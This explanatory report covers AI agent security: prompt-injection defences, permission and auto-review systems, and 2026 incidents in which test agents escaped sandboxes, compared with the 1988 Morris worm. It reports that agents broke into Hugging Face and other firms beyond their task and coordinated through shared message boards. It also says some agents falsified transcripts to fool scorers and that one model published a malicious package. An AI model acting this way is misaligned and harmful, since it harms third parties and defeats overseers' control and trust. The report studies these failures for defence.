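Browser agents are also hard to restrict with rules because they act through clicks and keystrokes, and it isn't easy to tell from a click whether the agent is making a payment or running a search. ceLLMate, a research system, therefore checks the messages the browser sends to websites, where the purpose of an action is clearer.

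Information-flow control can become too restrictive as labels accumulate. If a model reads ten documents and writes one paragraph, nobody can reliably tell which documents influenced it, so the paragraph must carry the labels of all ten. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* warns that eventually every piece of data can carry every label. A strict system would then block almost everything the agent tries to do.

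A programmer can write a parameterised query once because a shop's order page always does the same job. CaMeL comes close to this when the user's request determines the steps, but it helps much less when the agent has to discover the steps as it works.

### Would better models be enough?

If models almost never fell for prompt injection, developers could avoid many of these drawbacks. The evidence that they almost never do has become fairly strong. When Peters-Gill and colleagues tested GPT-5.5 without CaMeL, it resisted all 949 attacks. In an independent evaluation that Anthropic commissioned, attackers succeeded in an average of 0.09% of attempts against its latest models with no extra safeguards (Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026)).

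*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* accepts that better models can greatly reduce successful attacks but argues that they shouldn't be the only protection. Ordinary language is ambiguous, so a model may misread what its user allowed. Its behaviour can also vary between runs, or change when an attacker rewords a message. A reference monitor applies its rules regardless of the model's conclusions. Engineers can inspect those rules and tighten them without retraining the model.

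The low attack success rates don't refute the case for limits outside the model. Peters-Gill and colleagues caution that GPT-5.5's perfect score may reflect the particular attacks in their benchmark, and that stronger adaptive attacks have succeeded against every leading model tested in a large competition. A low failure rate may be acceptable for an agent that drafts e-mails for its user to check, but it is harder to accept for one that can send any file to anyone, because an attacker can try thousands of times. Outside limits also help when the agent makes a mistake with no attacker involved.

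But a reference monitor is only as good as its rules and the software that enforces them. A capable agent may find a way around a poorly built sandbox, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026. For open-ended tasks, where nobody knows how to write good rules, developers will have to depend heavily on the model.

### What leading products turn on by default

Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, has relatively strict defaults. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* explains that it runs without network access and that the operating system enforces a sandbox, which usually confines it to the user's current project. Codex has to ask before it acts outside these limits.

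Google's Chrome browser uses several layers of defense for its Gemini agent. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes a second model that checks each proposed action without seeing the web pages, an idea partly inspired by CaMeL. Chrome also restricts the websites on which the agent can act, though Google began with a simpler version than it had designed. The agent is meant to pause before it buys something or sends a message, and it can't read the user's stored passwords. Gemini Spark, another Google agent, asks for confirmation before every task that involves web browsing, according to Google's *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse*.

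Claude Code used to ask users before running commands or changing files. It also offered a sandbox, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls "high-maintenance" because users have to configure it for each new capability. Since August 2026, new sessions on most individual and team plans have started in auto mode, in which another AI system checks the agent's actions and blocks those it judges dangerous. Anthropic announced in October that it would extend auto mode to most of its Claude apps.

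### Users who approve without reading

Anthropic made the change partly because Claude Code's users were accepting 97% of permission requests. Most requests were probably harmless, so the rate alone doesn't show carelessness. The company therefore hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them its purpose, and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command.

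Only 13.6% of the testers refused the command, while auto mode blocked it in 89% of cases. Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic had a commercial interest in the result, and the testers weren't working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than usual. Still, the gap is very large, and the decline over a session fits with people getting tired of reading requests.

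Frequent permission requests also lead people to remove protections. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions began with permission checks turned off. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) found that a sizable minority of Codex users at OpenAI had approved every command beginning with "python", which lets the agent run almost any program it writes.

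OpenAI offers a similar automatic reviewer for Codex. In OpenAI's own tests, it stopped 99.3% of simulated prompt injections that tried to steal secrets, upload data or run an attacker's code, and 90.3% of dangerous actions that an overeager agent might take by itself. But Trębacz and colleagues warn that testers sometimes misled the reviewer, and they don't expect such systems to give firm guarantees. Like Claude Code's auto mode, it replaces a tired person with a more attentive model, whereas CaMeL's interpreter follows fixed rules.

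A sandbox reduces the number of decisions anyone has to make. In an illustrative sample from OpenAI's internal use, 9,280 of 10,000 actions stayed inside Codex's sandbox and needed no approval. The automatic reviewer checked the other 720 and refused seven. People may also pay more attention when an agent asks them less often and each request covers more work. Claude Code's users rejected 3% of requests about single actions, but 39% of the plans it showed them before starting work. They probably rejected many of those plans because of their quality rather than their safety.

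## The 1988 worm and the 2026 agent break-ins

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing got out of their sandbox and broke into another company, although nobody had told them to. The internet had a comparable shock in November 1988, when a student's experimental program spread out of control. In each case the people responsible said they had not meant to cause damage.

### The Morris worm

On 2 November 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a worm that spread between computers running Unix. It got in by exploiting software flaws, using trust between machines, and guessing passwords from a list of 432 common ones (Krzyzanowski, *Malware & Sandboxing*, 2024). Bellovin notes that it contained nothing malicious, but it multiplied so fast that it clogged the machines it reached.

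Morris said he had wanted to show how weak network security was. His worm checked whether each computer already had a copy, and usually left if it did. Because an administrator could fake a positive result, Morris made the worm install itself anyway every seventh time it got one. He badly underestimated how often the copies would contact each machine. A computer contacted 700 times would end up running about 100 copies. A friend sent an anonymous message explaining how to stop the worm, but the network was so congested that it arrived too late.

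The usual estimate is that the worm infected 6,000 computers. Paul Graham, a friend of Morris, later recalled that this number came from someone's guess that the internet had about 60,000 computers and that the worm had reached 10% of them. Estimates of the damage ranged from $100,000 to $10 million.

In 1990 a jury convicted Morris under the 1986 Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. The judge gave him three years' probation, 400 hours of community service and a fine of $10,050. Morris appealed, arguing that prosecutors should have had to prove he intended the damage. The court held that intending the unauthorised access was enough.

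### What CERT could and could not do

Before the worm, victims of a break-in had few places to go for help. In 1986 the astronomer Cliff Stoll, who helped run the computers at a California laboratory, traced a 75-cent accounting error to an intruder. In Bellovin's account, the FBI wasn't interested in so small a loss, and Stoll's managers asked why he was wasting his time. Tracking the intruder took almost a year.

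Within weeks of the worm, the US Defense Department's research agency set up the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University. It gave victims one place to report break-ins, told software makers about flaws and published advice on fixing them. It received 6 incident reports in 1988 and 137,529 in 2003. Other countries and large organisations founded similar teams, which formed an international forum in 1990. Bellovin counts information-sharing among the improvements since 1988.

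CERT could not order a company to write a fix. At first it generally kept flaws secret until a fix was ready, and critics complained that this let companies delay. From 2000 it normally published a flaw 45 days after the initial report, whether or not a fix existed, which gave companies a reason to hurry. It had no similar way to press computer owners to install fixes. Slammer spread six months after Microsoft had released a fix for the flaw it used.

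### How OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol or on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be very persistent. Each agent had to exploit a flaw in a program and retrieve a hidden piece of text called a flag. OpenAI ran the agents without some of the safeguards it uses in its public products, to see the models' full abilities. The agents were supposed to work alone and without internet access.

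The test, ExploitGym, had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Some of those were probably impossible. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that agents stuck on such tasks began leaving each other messages on a shared internal service, then used flaws in that service to reach the internet.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, supplied three outside investigators. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

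The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find clues about how to fool the scoring program, rather than to find answers. Within hours of making contact, they had worked out how to produce the flag for any task, but they assumed that the scoring program also checked how they had obtained it. OpenAI's version of the test made no such check, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

OpenAI's technical report says the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also broke into OpenAI's own research systems, where they could read 956 stored secrets, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*.

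| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using the message board and notices unauthorised internet access |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert. Staff trace it to ExploitGym and decide not to stop the test |
| 5 July | After an outage, OpenAI finds that someone has taken over the shared service, and starts repairs |
| 7 July | The tests resume |
| 8 July | Agents regain internet access |
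| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing who was behind it |
| 17 July | OpenAI, a customer of Hugging Face, asks whether its own data is affected |
| 19–20 July | OpenAI investigates a new alert and connects its agents to the attack |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its involvement |

The June alert was a good opportunity to prevent the attack, because staff had correctly identified the test, the message board and the agents' movement through the network. OpenAI says the managers who handled the July outage did not understand why the messages mattered.

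Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company uses a language model to sort security alerts, and several signals together exposed the attack. When its staff tried to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events with commercial AI models, the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because the logs contained attack code. The staff switched to an open-weight model on their own computers. Hugging Face also reported the attack to the police, without knowing that the attacker was one of its customers.

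### Break-ins at Anthropic, Meta and Google

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search the records of 141,006 test runs. On 30 July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that Claude models had broken into three organisations. The two that Anthropic had been able to reach had not noticed the break-ins.

According to the prompts, the models had no internet access, but a setup mistake had left them connected. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target. An internal research model broke into another company and stopped when it worked out that the target was real. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in the public repository for Python software, and 15 real systems installed it within about an hour. The model then used a password from one of those systems to get into a security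 company's database.

At first Anthropic called these incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment, which is how well the models' behaviour matches what their developers intend. It reasoned that the models had believed they were in a simulation. On 9 September Anthropic withdrew much of that explanation and added a fourth incident, from January. It now judged the behaviour misaligned because the models interpreted evidence in whatever way let them continue and were willing to cause harm to finish a task.

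To test what Mythos 5 had believed, Anthropic restarted it at points in the original run and changed the evidence it saw. Stronger hints that the internet was real made the model mention possible harm more often but hardly changed what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable. The research model's decision to stop may have been luck, because it usually continued when Anthropic reran that part of the test. In a simulation of its own incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. Those models said they thought the test was simulated, which was true, so the result is only a rough guide to what they would do on the real internet.

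Meta said on 5 August that one of its models had hacked another company. Huo (2026), in *Meta AI breaches external firm during security testing sandbox error*, called Meta's statement "very brief and vague". Google's Gemini broke into three companies in May. According to Willison, who collected reports of these cases, Google had known about the Gemini break-ins since July but confirmed them only on 18 September, after the Wall Street Journal asked. Google said it had seen no need to tell the public because Gemini had done no harm and had stopped once it recognised that a company was real.

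Irregular, which runs security tests for AI developers, was involved in the Anthropic, Meta and Google cases, and in a separate one at OpenAI. One contractor's mistakes therefore affected four of the largest developers, much as one faulty update from CrowdStrike affected thousands of its customers.

From 25 to 28 July, days after OpenAI's announcement, agents at Britain's AI Security Institute, a government tester, also took unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. The institute had deliberately given them internet access. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried and failed to get malicious code into a stranger's open-source project, and created a second account to vouch for the code. Anthropic's statement that its models never concealed their actions covers only its own four incidents, not this one.

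### When the attacker is the company's own agent

Bellovin's table of internet attackers since 1988 lists people who hacked for fun, then thieves, then spies. Defenders assumed that someone of this kind was trying to break in. Morris's worm fits that assumption despite his mistake, because he chose which weaknesses it exploited and wrote every instruction it followed. OpenAI's staff gave their agents a task, but the agents themselves decided to attack Hugging Face while working on it.

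Some agents recorded doubts. One wrote that the attack was "arguably unauthorized" but went ahead. Another waited until a different agent posted "GO", which it treated as permission. A few refused to take part. Of 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% joined in.

Komaitis (2026) argues in *The Real Lesson of OpenAI's 'Rogue' Agent Isn't Alignment* that the internet's systems of trust can establish who is connecting but not whether an agent is doing what its owner authorised. The agents at Hugging Face used genuine passwords that users had accidentally exposed, so a system that checked only the password would have let them in.

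The cryptographer Matthew Green saw a closer link to 1988. In a passage that Willison reprinted, he pointed out that the agents had left instructions that changed what other agents did. If personal agents passed on such instructions by e-mail or in shared documents, the instructions could spread like a worm. This kind of worm would need only agents that read and act on each other's messages, whereas Morris's worm needed flaws in particular programs.

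### Whether containment can still work

SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* calls the Hugging Face attack a "classic containment failure". It advises companies to isolate any system that runs code, keep important passwords out of it and watch for programs that behave like very fast intruders. OpenAI's technical report also says that old principles such as least privilege still apply.

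This is convincing for the Anthropic, Meta and Google cases. Anthropic says its incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been cut off from the internet as intended. An ordinary check of the network connection would probably have revealed the mistake. The models used simple methods such as guessing weak passwords.

It is less convincing for OpenAI, whose agents found flaws nobody knew about. They also regained internet access the day after the tests resumed, although OpenAI had just repaired the service they were using. OpenAI concluded that no single control is fully reliable and that companies need several independent ones.

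Even several controls may not be enough if agents can communicate. Suppose a sandbox has two barriers, and each agent independently has a 1% chance of finding a way past each one. An agent alone would get past both about once in 10,000 attempts. But if 1,200 agents share what they find, the group needs only one success against each barrier. The chance that all 1,200 fail against a given barrier is 0.99^1200, or about 6 in a million. Agents that use the same model tend to fail in the same places, so the real odds should be better for the defender. Still, preventing agents from communicating may matter as much as adding another barrier.

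Monitoring offers a second defence. OpenAI says that its current system, which reads models' written reasoning, would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. But Anthropic found that one of its own new monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because it accepted the model's written reasoning that the internet was simulated. Anthropic's other new monitors, which can block actions as they happen, caught such behaviour reliably in tests.

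### Pauses, new rules and outside review

In July OpenAI shut down the research model, ending all training and use of it. It also paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards successful behaviour, for its newest models intended for release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold in late August. OpenAI now requires monitoring of its strongest models' reasoning whenever they use tools in reinforcement learning or in tests. Staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that one of the most severe alerts is false. The June alert was genuine, so this rule would have called for a pause if OpenAI had classed the alert as one of the most severe.

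Outside review began quickly but was narrow. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI and received about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models. METR and OpenAI agreed on seven questions, six of them similar to ones METR had already published. OpenAI set the period and could remove confidential information from the report. The review did not assess the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards or OpenAI's own investigation. The investigators admitted that they had considered whether a harsh report would discourage other companies from inviting outsiders, and that this had influenced some of the wording, but they stood by their conclusions.

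The evidence was difficult to use. Agents had falsified some of the recorded actions in at least 96 of the transcripts, apparently to practise fooling the scorer. There was also so much evidence that the investigators relied on AI agents for much of the analysis, and these agents often made mistakes.

Anthropic's agreement with METR is broader, though it too depends on the company's consent. It runs for at least eight weeks, covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and allows employees to share confidential information.

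In September, independent researchers without such access reported that OpenAI's agents had used public wikis as another message board, and that in May agents had attacked RubyGems, a public store of software packages. OpenAI had not disclosed the RubyGems attack.

### Reporting duties and the comparison with 1988

In August, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) published a letter about Meta's incident that called for federal rules on testing, containment and disclosure. California already requires large AI developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state, normally within 15 days. Losing control of a model counts only if it causes death or injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls also counts, if the deception shows a greater risk of catastrophe. OpenAI's case might qualify because its agents falsified records, though they were trying to fool a scoring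 program rather than people. Gemini's break-ins probably would not. European law also requires reports of serious incidents, but lawyers disagree about whether it covers tests.

OpenAI told Hugging Face the same day it identified its agents as the attackers, and it told the public the next day. Google's case took about four months to become public, and Anthropic's January incident took about eight. The Morris worm could not have stayed hidden for months, because computers all over the network slowed down or stopped within hours.

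The worm was also easier for outsiders to investigate than the 2026 break-ins. Programmers at Berkeley, MIT and elsewhere captured copies and began taking them apart within days, without needing anyone's permission. Cornell, whose student had written the worm, published its own inquiry, but nobody had to rely on Cornell for the facts. In 2026 most of the evidence was in the developers' private records, and some victims did not know that anything had happened. CERT could learn about a flaw from anyone who found it, but a similar centre for agents would often depend on what developers chose to report, unless the law gave it access to their records.
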